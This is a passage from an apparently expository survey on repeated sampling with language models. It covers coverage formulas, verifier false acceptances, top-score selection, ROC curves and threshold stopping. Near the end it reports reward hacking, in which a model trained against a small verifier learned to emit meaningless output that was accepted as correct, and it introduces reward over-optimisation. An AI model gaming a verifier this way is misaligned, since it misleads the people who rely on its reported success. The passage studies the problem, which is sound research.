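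The full set of success counts narrows the range of possible failure rates, but sometimes not by much. Singh and Singh used the logs from Brown and colleagues to work out how closely 16 samples per question could pin down the failure rate at 1,000 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the highest failure rate compatible with the counts was 183 times the lowest, and for the 70-billion-parameter version it was over 2,600 times. With 64 samples per question, the range for both models shrank to about 3%. Adding questions without drawing more samples for each one doesn't narrow the range in this way.

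### Questions the model never solves

If p = 0 for some share of the questions, coverage approaches 1 minus that share as n grows. Raising that limit requires a change that makes p positive for some of those questions, such as a different model or prompt.

In an extreme case found by Brown and colleagues, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained little code. Sometimes the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the key at least once on every question but one in a sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the key was wrong on that question.

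A run of failures can't prove that p = 0. After 10,000 failures, any value up to about 0.0003 remains plausible, because even at that value there is a 5% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. A model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write a correct answer if it keeps sampling. But when p is far below 1/n, all n samples will almost certainly fail, just as they would if p were 0.

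In the logs that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no success on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. Counting those problems as p = 0 gives a failure rate of 71.3% at 1,000 samples. A standard statistical correction, which gives each of them a small positive p, lowers the rate to 67.8%. The choice matters more at larger n, because a question with p = 0.0003 has only a 26% chance of getting a correct answer in 1,000 draws but is practically certain to get one in 100,000.

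### Are repeated draws from one model independent?

The analysis so far assumes that draws are independent given the question, which should hold when each draw starts afresh from the same prompt. Brown and colleagues sampled this way, and their answers varied only because they used a positive temperature.

Bay and Yearick checked the assumption on another public log, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If the model had been better at a problem in some sessions than in others, its success rates on that problem would have differed between sessions by more than chance would explain. They differed by barely more, and the excess corresponds to a correlation of 0.0007 between two attempts at the same problem in the same session, where 0 means independence and 1 means that a session's attempts all succeed or all fail together. At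 p = 0.1, this correlation raises the chance that ten draws all fail from 34.9% to about 35.0%.

In the same log, the results of two attempts at a randomly chosen problem had a correlation of 0.40, nearly all of it due to differences in difficulty between problems. The test covers only one small model from 2024 at one temperature, but the result matches what we would expect from the sampling procedure.

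Extra draws at temperature 0 add nothing if the text never changes. Each question then has p = 0 or p = 1, so coverage stays at the average success rate, the lower bound derived above. It is a mistake to measure p at a positive temperature and then apply the formula to draws at temperature 0.

Draws that share part of their context can be strongly dependent. Suppose a model writes one opening step and then ten continuations of it. The opening is sound half the time. Each continuation succeeds with probability 0.4 after a sound opening and never after a bad one, so each answer has a 0.2 chance of being correct. Ten answers with separately drawn openings would include a correct one 89% of the time. The ten continuations do so only 50% of the time, because they all fail when the opening is bad. The calculation is the same as for a mixture of easy and hard questions, with openings in place of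 questions. Bay and Yearick also note that attempts with a long shared beginning are more alike than attempts that branch early.

Draws also depend on each other when a model sees its earlier attempts, so Kazdan and colleagues don't forecast results for methods that work this way, such as code repair guided by error messages.

### Mixing two models

If one model never solves certain questions, drawing some of the samples from a second model might help. How much it helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same questions.

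Suppose models A and B each have p = 0.5 on half of the questions and p = 0 on the rest. Ten draws from either one alone give 50% coverage. Five draws from each still give 50% if both models can solve the same half. If each can solve only the half that the other can't, coverage is 97%. If A's and B's success rates are independent across questions, coverage is 73%. In all three cases both models have the same average success rate, and all draws are independent given the question.

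Splitting n draws evenly between two models, A and B, is never worse than choosing one of them at random for the whole benchmark. On a given question, let X be the chance that n draws from A all fail, and Y the same for B. With n/2 draws from each, all n fail with probability √(XY), which is at most (X + Y)/2, the chance of failure when the model is chosen at random. The same inequality holds after averaging over questions. Beating the better model is harder. Iyengar shows that moving some of A's draws to B raises coverage only if B does better than A on the questions A still fails, weighting each question by its chance of remaining unsolved.

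Real models often fail this test or pass it narrowly. On the 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models would add 5 percentage points of coverage if their success rates were unrelated, but the real gain was 1.6 points. Iyengar's method, which estimates the correlation from a small sample of answers, predicted 2.4 points. Across all model pairs tested on MATH and CodeContests, assuming unrelated success rates overstated the gain by up to about 7 points.

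Even many varied systems can all fail on the same problems. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. None of them resolved 26 of the issues, so choosing the best recorded attempt for each issue would resolve at most 94.8%. Some of those 26 may be defective rather than hard, like the GSM8K question with the wrong answer key.

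## What happens when the verifier accepts some wrong answers?

If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return an answer, but on any one question it doesn't make the returned answer more likely to be correct. The chance of a correct final answer therefore rises with n only up to the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct), which can be low on hard questions. If p = 0.05, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives at most a 32% chance of success, while a perfect verifier would approach 100%.

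### Deriving the formula

Suppose that, on a given question, the verifier accepts each correct answer with probability t and each wrong answer with probability f. A draw is then correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong but accepted with probability b = f(1 − p). The verifier accepts a draw with probability s = a + b, and precision is a/s.

A system that stops at the first acceptance returns a correct answer on draw i if the verifier rejects the first i − 1 draws and then accepts a correct one. This has probability (1 − s)^(i−1)·a. Adding up these probabilities for all n draws gives a geometric series, and so

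success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor is precision, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. The chance of returning a wrong answer is the same expression with b/s in place of a/s. If f = 0, precision is 1 and the chance of returning a correct answer reduces to the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − tp)^n.

A system can also draw all n answers and return a random one from those the verifier accepted. Iyengar proves that the formula stays the same, because each accepted answer is correct with probability a/s and the random choice does not depend on correctness. Stopping at the first acceptance therefore gives the same accuracy with less computation.

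With p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.045, b is 0.095 and s is 0.14.

| Samples | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Correct with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 35.9% | 47.0% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 52.8% | 22.1% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 30.6% | 64.5% | 4.9% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.1% | 67.8% | 0.1% | 92.3% |
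| 100 | 32.1% | 67.9% | under 0.1% | 99.4% |

False acceptances also end the search early. The first acceptance comes after 1/s = 7.1 draws on average, and the accepted answer is wrong about two times in three. With a perfect verifier, the search would take 20 draws on average and end with a correct answer.

### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling a/s is higher than p exactly when t is higher than f. Dividing both sides of tp/s > p by p and multiplying by s gives t > tp + f(1 − p), which simplifies to t(1 − p) > f(1 − p).

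Odds make the size of the improvement easier to see. The ratio of correct to wrong answers is p/(1 − p) before verification and

a/b = (p/(1 − p)) × (t/f)

afterwards, so the verifier multiplies the odds by t/f. In the example, the odds go from 1 to 19 up to 9 to 19, which is 32%. Raising the ceiling to 90% would take odds of 9 to 1, and so a t/f of 171. With t still at 0.9, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

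When f is 0, rejecting many correct answers only makes the system draw more samples. When f is above 0, it also lowers the ceiling, and drawing more samples can't make up for that. In the example, halving t from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 32% to 19%.

A ceiling above p also doesn't guarantee an improvement at small n. With one sample, the success rate is tp, which is below p unless the verifier accepts every correct answer. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged a coding agent's patches. One attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of issues without the verifier, but 25.1% when the system withheld patches the verifier rejected.

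Errors add up when a task has several steps and the system must accept an answer to each one before starting the next. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a preprint, derives the same error probability, b/s, for retrying until acceptance and applies it to such chains. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task, a chain of k steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 98% precision at every step (q = 0.02), a chain of 20 steps fails about 33% of the time.

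### Can a weak model catch up by sampling more?

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model with unlimited samples can match a strong model with one. They used HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 programming problems, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Extended versions of both, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more tests per task. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct.

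Stroebl and colleagues removed tasks with faulty or contradictory tests, which left 150 from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+. On these tasks, the original tests accepted every program that passed the extended ones, so t was 1 and all losses came from false acceptances. The models ranged from CodeGen-6B to GPT-4o, all released before 2025. For each task, the researchers drew at least 200 programs per model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. The average of this share over tasks estimates the ceiling for unlimited sampling.

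The ceiling rose almost linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy. Several of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so they couldn't match it with any number of samples. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the MBPP+ tasks.

The ceilings are estimates. Precision can't be calculated for a task if the model never passes the original tests. Command Light never passed them on a substantial share of HumanEval+ tasks, even with 1,000 samples per task. The extended tests may also miss some errors, in which case the true ceilings are lower than estimated.

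Most of the wrongly accepted programs had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't reveal the mistake. Others failed on empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. Programs that passed only the original tests also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct programs did.

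### Why the best n can be small

Under the formula, the chance of success never falls as n grows. There is a finite best n only if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing, as it may be when a program with a hidden bug goes into use. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct answer a score of 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −c, with c set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They replayed their 200 samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders to find the n with the highest average score. If c is high enough, the best n is zero. At c = 4, it was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though the score did not penalize computation.

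A single question can't produce this result. Suppose the verifier accepts each draw with probability s, where a is the probability that a draw is correct and accepted, and b is the probability that it is wrong and accepted. The i-th draw is the first accepted with probability (1 − s)^(i−1)·s, and it is also correct with probability (1 − s)^(i−1)·a. Dividing the second by the first gives a/s for every i, so an answer accepted on the hundredth draw is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, the expected score after up to n draws is ((a − cb)/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n). This keeps rising with n if a is greater than cb, but if a is less than cb, it is best to draw no answers.

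Over many questions, answers accepted late are less trustworthy because they tend to come from hard questions. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the other 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The verifier has t = 1 and f = 0.25 on both. The table is calculated from these values.

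| Attempt | Share of unanswered tasks that are hard | Precision of an acceptance on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |
| Limit | 100% | 37% |

Precision stays at 96% on an easy task and 37% on a hard task at every attempt, and only the mix of remaining tasks changes.

One more attempt raises the expected score if its precision is above c/(1 + c). At c = 1 this threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. At c = 4 it is 80%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile. At c = 10 it is 91%, and the system shouldn't attempt any of the tasks. If the system could tell easy tasks from hard ones, it would do better to keep sampling on the easy ones and, at c = 1, skip the hard ones. A small limit on n is a compromise for when it can't.

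The pattern depends on what varies between questions. Suppose every question has p = 0.2 and t = 1, but the tests accept half of all wrong answers on half of the questions and none on the rest. Precision is then 50% on the first attempt, 60% on the second and 71% on the third, because poor tests tend to accept a wrong answer early, and late acceptances come mostly from questions with good tests. This might help explain a result that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't account for, though nobody seems to have tested it. False acceptances became much more common with each attempt for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually more common for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best n was much higher, especially when c was low.

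The mix of questions also makes it easy to overestimate the ceiling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025, preprint) defines "verifier gain" as precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy, and describes precision as the limit of resampling until acceptance. That is exact for one question, but precision over a whole benchmark gives more weight to easy questions, because the verifier accepts more of their answers. Suppose t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, with p = 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on another. Precision over all accepted answers is 90%. But a system that resamples until acceptance returns one answer to each question, and these are correct with probabilities 0.99 and 0.50, an average of 74%.

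Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the measured improvement for 144 pairs of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per question. The two correlated well, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, but the correlation doesn't show that verifier gain accurately predicts the size of the improvement.

### Accepted answers that are wrong, and wrong answers that get accepted

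The probability that an accepted answer is wrong, which is 1 minus precision, is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, f, which is the probability that a wrong answer is accepted. In these coding experiments, accepted answers were more likely to be wrong when they came from weak models, but strong models had the higher false acceptance rate.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar calculated f from their data on HumanEval and found that it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of their result, but the two results concern different quantities and can both be true. The table below combines the two values of f with made-up success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, for 1,000 answers from each model and a verifier that accepts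 every correct answer.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The tests catch nearly all of the weak model's mistakes, but it makes so many that wrong programs are still a larger share of its accepted answers than of the strong model's. The strong model's f is high, probably because its wrong programs fail only in unusual cases that a short test suite doesn't cover.

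The false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the model and the tests, so anyone who changes the model has to measure it again. When the verifier gives a score, adjusting the acceptance threshold can remove the difference between models, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust.

The same caution applies when language models check answers. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from 2024 and 2025 on nine benchmarks. Better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept those from unrelated models. Models gained the least from checking their own answers. One possible reason is that some models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

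### The case for a large n

With good tests, the ceiling can be too high to matter at practical values of n. In the first example, lowering f from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the ceiling to 98%.

Iyengar gives a bound on how much reliability is lost when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose each draw is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A second verifier treats correct answers identically but never accepts a wrong one, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − tp)^n. Given the same n draws, the two lead to different results only if the first accepts at least one wrong answer, which has probability at most nf(1 − p). The first verifier's success rate is therefore lower by at most nf(1 − p). With p = 0.05 and ten draws, the loss is less than 1 percentage point if f = 0.001. If f = 0.1, the bound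 is 95 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The loss is certain to be small when n is well below 1/f.

Brown and colleagues make the practical case for drawing many samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The models and prices are from 2024.

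But those percentages measure coverage, and a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests. A wrong patch that passes therefore counts as a success, so the experiment can't detect false acceptances. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would also have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original tests as both the verifier and the standard for correctness. They add that developers rarely have human-written tests for a new task, and that tests written by a model may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

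Brown and colleagues report faults in the tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same patch. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the output passes on some runs and fails on others. The overall results were similar when they left out the affected problems. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected supposedly correct solutions, in some cases because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

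Iyengar's experiment on CodeContests used the tests printed with each problem as the verifier and the full set of tests to decide correctness. On most problems, no wrong programs passed the printed tests, but on a few problems many did. The success rate was 2.9% with a budget of 4 samples per problem, 7.1% with 16, 11.0% with 64 and 15.3% with 256, with budgets measured in samples from an 8-billion-parameter model. Success was still rising at the largest budget, as the formula predicts when f is zero on most questions.

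Critics and advocates of large n are therefore mostly describing different verifiers. HumanEval's original tests missed so many errors that they capped weak models' accuracy at a low level, while CodeContests' printed tests caught enough errors for hundreds of samples to remain useful. In both cases, the relevant f is the one for questions the model finds hard, because those questions need many samples.

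### Adding a second check

A developer can raise the ceiling by adding a second check and accepting only answers that pass both. If the checks make independent mistakes, their t values multiply, and so do their f values. In the first example, a second check with t = 0.95 and f = 0.3 raises t/f from 9 to 28.5 and the ceiling from 32% to 60%. However, the two checks together reject more correct answers, since t falls from 0.9 to 0.855. The gain is smaller if the same wrong answers pass both checks, as often happens when the second check is another call to the same model.

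*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) applies this idea to small language models, which make mistakes when they check arithmetic. The model writes code to test the calculations in each answer, and the system discards the answers that fail. A second check then scores the rest. On the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.2 1B with repeated sampling and both checks outperformed the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Kang and colleagues also prove, for a simple case in which half of all answers are correct, that rejecting more wrong answers raises the success rate of best-of-n whenever n is at least 2.

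### False acceptances in training data

When developers use a verifier to filter training data, the share of wrong answers in the dataset depends on how they choose among the accepted answers. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, keeping every accepted answer gives a dataset in which only 10% of answers are wrong, but 82% are to the easy question. Keeping one accepted answer per question represents both questions equally, but raises the share of wrong answers to 26%.

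Sampling longer on hard questions makes this worse. If t = 1, the definition of s gives 1 − p = (1 − s)/(1 − f), so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

f(1 − s)/((1 − f)s).

When f = 0.05, 5% of accepted answers are wrong on questions where the verifier accepts one attempt in two, and 37% are wrong where it accepts one in eight. Where it accepts only one in twenty, every accepted answer is wrong, because false acceptances alone produce that rate.

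The preprint *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result and tests it on mathematics problems. Human experts re-examined answers that a verifier had accepted, grouped by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. They judged 28% of the accepted answers to be wrong when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that judged the same kinds of answers produced the same trend but much lower rates, 24% and 13% in the last group. The paper also counts an acceptance as false if faulty reasoning happens to reach the right result, a stricter standard than checking the final answer alone.

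They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. With two samples per problem, they collected 5,246 pairs, and the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.9% to 21.7%. With 16 samples, they collected 16,241 pairs, but the trained model averaged only 20.7%. False acceptances may not be the only reason for the lower score. Rao and colleagues argue that even a correct answer is harder to learn from if the model rarely produces it, because learning it requires a larger change to the model. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

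Stroebl and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that false acceptances could limit how far developers can improve reasoning models with filtered data, unless they start from a stronger model or have a more accurate verifier.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and earns a reward when the verifier accepts its answer. *TinyV* (2025) found that rejecting correct answers slows learning, especially early on, because the model gets less useful feedback. Accepting wrong answers can do more damage, because training rewards the model for finding whatever the verifier accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to produce meaningless output that a small language-model verifier accepted as correct. The model's accuracy on separate tests fell, and training eventually collapsed. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise during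 training, so a rate measured beforehand can be far too low by the end.

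## What happens when the verifier prefers a wrong answer?

If a verifier scores a wrong answer above the correct one, drawing more samples can make top-score selection less reliable. The first few samples usually help, because they make it more likely that at least one is correct. Later samples mostly raise the chance that the overrated answer appears and is selected. In the example below, success rises from 30% with one sample to about 80% with eight, then falls to 13% with a hundred. Under pass/fail selection with a fixed threshold, success on a single question levels off at the verifier's precision and never falls.

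### One overrated answer

Suppose that 30% of a model's samples for some question are correct, and 2% give one particular wrong answer that the verifier scores above the correct one. The other 68% are also wrong and get low scores. Top-score selection succeeds if the pool of n samples contains at least one correct answer and no copy of the overrated one. The overrated answer is absent with probability 0.98^n. That includes the case where all n samples score low, which has probability 0.68^n, so

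success = 0.98^n − 0.68^n.

| Samples | Pool contains a correct answer | Pool contains the overrated answer | Returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 5.9% | 62.7% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 14.9% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 33.2% | 66.7% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 86.7% | 13.3% |

A pool of 100 samples contains 30 correct answers on average, but the verifier chooses the overrated answer over all of them if it appears even once. With 60 or more samples, the system is correct less often than if it had drawn only one.

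The best n is the point at which one more sample is no longer more likely to help than hurt. Another sample helps if it is correct and all the earlier ones scored low. It hurts if it is the overrated wrong answer and the system would otherwise have returned a correct one. After seven samples, the chance of helping is 0.30 × 0.68^7 = 2.0% and the chance of hurting is 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%. After eight, the chance of helping falls to 1.4%, so a ninth sample is more likely to hurt than help.

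Improving the verifier raises the best n surprisingly little. If low-scoring answers replaced enough of the overrated ones to leave those at only 0.2% of samples, the best n would be 15. The success rate would be 96.6% at 15 samples but would still fall to 82% at 100.

### The general formula

Let Y be the score of a randomly drawn correct answer, and H(y) the probability that a random sample scores below y. Assume for now that no two samples tie. The first sample is correct with probability p, and the other n − 1 samples all score below it with probability H(Y)^(n−1), averaged over the possible values of Y. Each of the n samples has the same chance of being both correct and top, and only one can be top, so

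success = np E[H(Y)^(n−1)].

Iyengar proves the formula in this form. H(Y) is the percentile of a correct answer's score, written as a fraction. In the example, correct answers fill the range from 0.68 to 0.98, so the average of H(Y)^(n−1) over that range is (0.98^n − 0.68^n)/(0.3n). Multiplying by 0.3n gives the earlier result, 0.98^n − 0.68^n.

The probability that all n samples score below a given percentile u is u^n, which goes to 0 as n grows. The returned answer therefore comes from closer and closer to the top of the score distribution, and its probability of being correct approaches the share of correct answers there. (If that share keeps fluctuating as the score rises, the probability may not converge.) In the example, the top-scoring 2% of answers are all wrong, so the probability goes to 0.

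Real judges often give whole-number marks, which produce ties. If the system breaks ties at random, then as it draws more answers, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those that get the highest mark the judge gives on that question. Suppose the judge in the example gave full marks to both the correct and the overrated answers. The limit would then be 30/32, or 94%. A judge that makes finer distinctions can do worse if it scores the overrated answers above the correct ones.

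The reliability of the top scores can also depend on the subject. Iyengar used Weaver, a system that combines several weak verifiers, to score answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% accuracy with 4 samples and up to 93% with 64, while selection by language-model judges gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing the top-scoring answer gave only about 43%, while accepting or rejecting answers with a single judge call gave 46–49%.

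### Wrong answers that judges favour

Language models used as judges have several known preferences unrelated to correctness. The literature review in the preprint *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that they favour their own outputs, and that they favour longer answers more than people do. Invented references and elaborate formatting influence both these models and human judges. Reward models also favour longer answers. Another preprint, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), adds that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

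Some of these preferences favour wrong answers. *BiasScope* (2026) found that the model Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, tended to choose answers that looked precise or detailed over simpler correct ones, even when the details were wrong. The preprint *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges with pairs of answers built around such features. One question is what happens if a phone keeps charging past 100%. The correct answer is simply that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites a 2021 paper in which phones supposedly died. Another wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

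A preference found in one judge may be absent or reversed in another. Most of the models tested in the preprint *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked answers down for filler while still rewarding completeness. The preprint *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found preferences for longer answers and for a judge's own outputs in models that judge answers to questions with images.

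A judge's preference for its own outputs can't affect best-of-n sampling if one model wrote every candidate. But length, tone and invented detail vary between samples from one model, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an extreme case. A preference for length wastes the extra samples if long answers are as likely to be correct as short ones, and it can make the final answer less reliable than a single sample if long answers are more often wrong.

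Judges can also share these mistakes. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a verifier's true acceptance rate, t, against its false acceptance rate, f, for every acceptance threshold. It starts at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at f = t = 1, where it accepts everything. Random scores give a diagonal line, while a perfect verifier's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

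In the example, 2 of every 70 wrong answers are overrated. As the threshold falls, the ROC curve first runs along the bottom to f = 0.029, because the verifier accepts the overrated answers before any correct ones. It then goes straight up to t = 1 and along the top. The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. Here it is 68/70, or 97%, which would look excellent in an evaluation of the verifier.

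With two samples, this area and p are all that matter. Either both samples are correct, or one is correct and the verifier has to score it above the wrong one:

success with 2 samples = p² + 2p(1 − p) × area.

This gives 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.971 = 49.8% in the example. At large n, the area says very little.

Dorner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proved that p and the ROC curve together determine success at every n for a single question. As n grows, success approaches a limit set by m, the slope of the curve at the origin:

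limit = mp/(mp + 1 − p).

Near the origin, t/f is about m, so a very strict threshold multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about m. In the example, m = 0, so the limit is 0. Random scores give m = 1, which leaves the success rate at p. With p = 0.3, a limit of 95% requires a slope m of about 44. If the curve rises vertically from the origin, some threshold accepts correct answers and no wrong ones, so the limit is 100%.

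Dorner and colleagues also show that success never falls as n grows if the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. On a concave curve, answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as answers with lower scores. The curve in the example is flat and then vertical, so it is not concave.

### Why small n can't predict large n

A verifier's success rate with few samples may not predict its success rate with many. Suppose we change any verifier so that it gives its highest score to a wrong answer that makes up 0.01% of samples. With ten samples, this changes the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for most experiments to detect. With 50,000 samples, the success rate is below 1%. If the top-scoring answer is correct instead, the success rate approaches 100%.

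Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier with a limit below 100% and any chosen n, two other verifiers give nearly identical results up to that n, but one has a limit of 0% and the other a limit of 100%. If the curve is known to be concave, it can't decline, but its limit could still be as high as 100%.

The theorem describes what could happen, but real curves are sometimes more regular. Iyengar used at most six patches per issue from SWE-bench Verified to forecast the results of top-score selection with up to 16 patches. A fitted power law was off by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Iyengar's own method, which models the distribution of scores, was off by 3.3 points and sensitive to the highest scores. At 16 patches, replacing the observed upper tail with that of a normal distribution turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

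Combining scores from many questions can also make a verifier look better than it is. On the same data, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for all issues combined but 0.75 within single issues, because the verifier gave higher scores to patches for easy issues. Best-of-n sampling chooses between answers to the same question, so 0.75 is the relevant figure.

### Stopping at a threshold

A system can draw answers until one scores above a threshold, instead of drawing n and keeping the best. If the threshold accepts the top 1/n of samples, this takes n draws on average, the same as best-of-n. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a question with a concave ROC curve, this method then succeeds at least as often as best-of-n.

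The threshold tends to return higher-scoring answers than best-of-n because it keeps drawing until an answer scores in the top 1/n, while best-of-n returns the best of its n answers even if they all score low. The percentile of the threshold's answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the top 1/n, so its chance of being below u is 1 − n(1 − u), or 0 where that expression is negative. With best-of-n the chance is u^n, which is never smaller. On a concave curve, higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to be correct.

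Without concavity, either method can perform better. The table shows both methods applied to the example, assuming the scores of correct answers differ slightly so that a threshold can fall between them.

| Average number of samples | Top-score selection | Stopping at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 84% |
| 20 | 67% | 60% |
| 50 | 36% | 0% |

At 50 samples, the threshold accepts only the top 2%, and all of those are wrong.

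Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models. The verifier reasoned about each answer and gave it a score from 0 to 10, usually averaged over five attempts. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, and their formulas closely matched the simulated success rates. They used the same answers for the ROC curves and the simulations, so the match supports the formulas but doesn't test how well they predict results for new answers. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical results with up to three samples, but their results diverged with more.

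They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers. They capped the threshold method at 25 samples and counted a question with no accepted answer as a failure. The threshold method did better for the same average number of samples, but its advantage disappeared as that number grew. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one when there were few samples, but a gap opened between them with more.

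But when both methods drew the same number of patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold tested once there were at least two patches. The threshold system picked at random from the patches it accepted, and because the number of draws was fixed, it couldn't use fewer on some issues and more on others. Setting a threshold also requires some knowledge of what scores to expect.

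*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, a preprint by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), adds a limit on how far the returned answers may depart from the model's own distribution. If the verifier accepts a share s of samples, stopping at the first acceptance makes each accepted answer 1/s times as common as it is in that distribution. Under a tight limit, the system therefore has to return some answers that the verifier rejects. Mukherjee and colleagues find that methods of this kind suit tight limits, while best-of-n suits loose ones.

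### Reward over-optimisation

Reward models often score quality on a continuous scale, and with these scores too, choosing from more answers can make the result worse. Researchers had often observed this effect, called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, before Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers, used these to choose among n answers, and scored the chosen answer with the large model. As n grew, the large model's score rose and then fell.

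They described the gain over a random answer with the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

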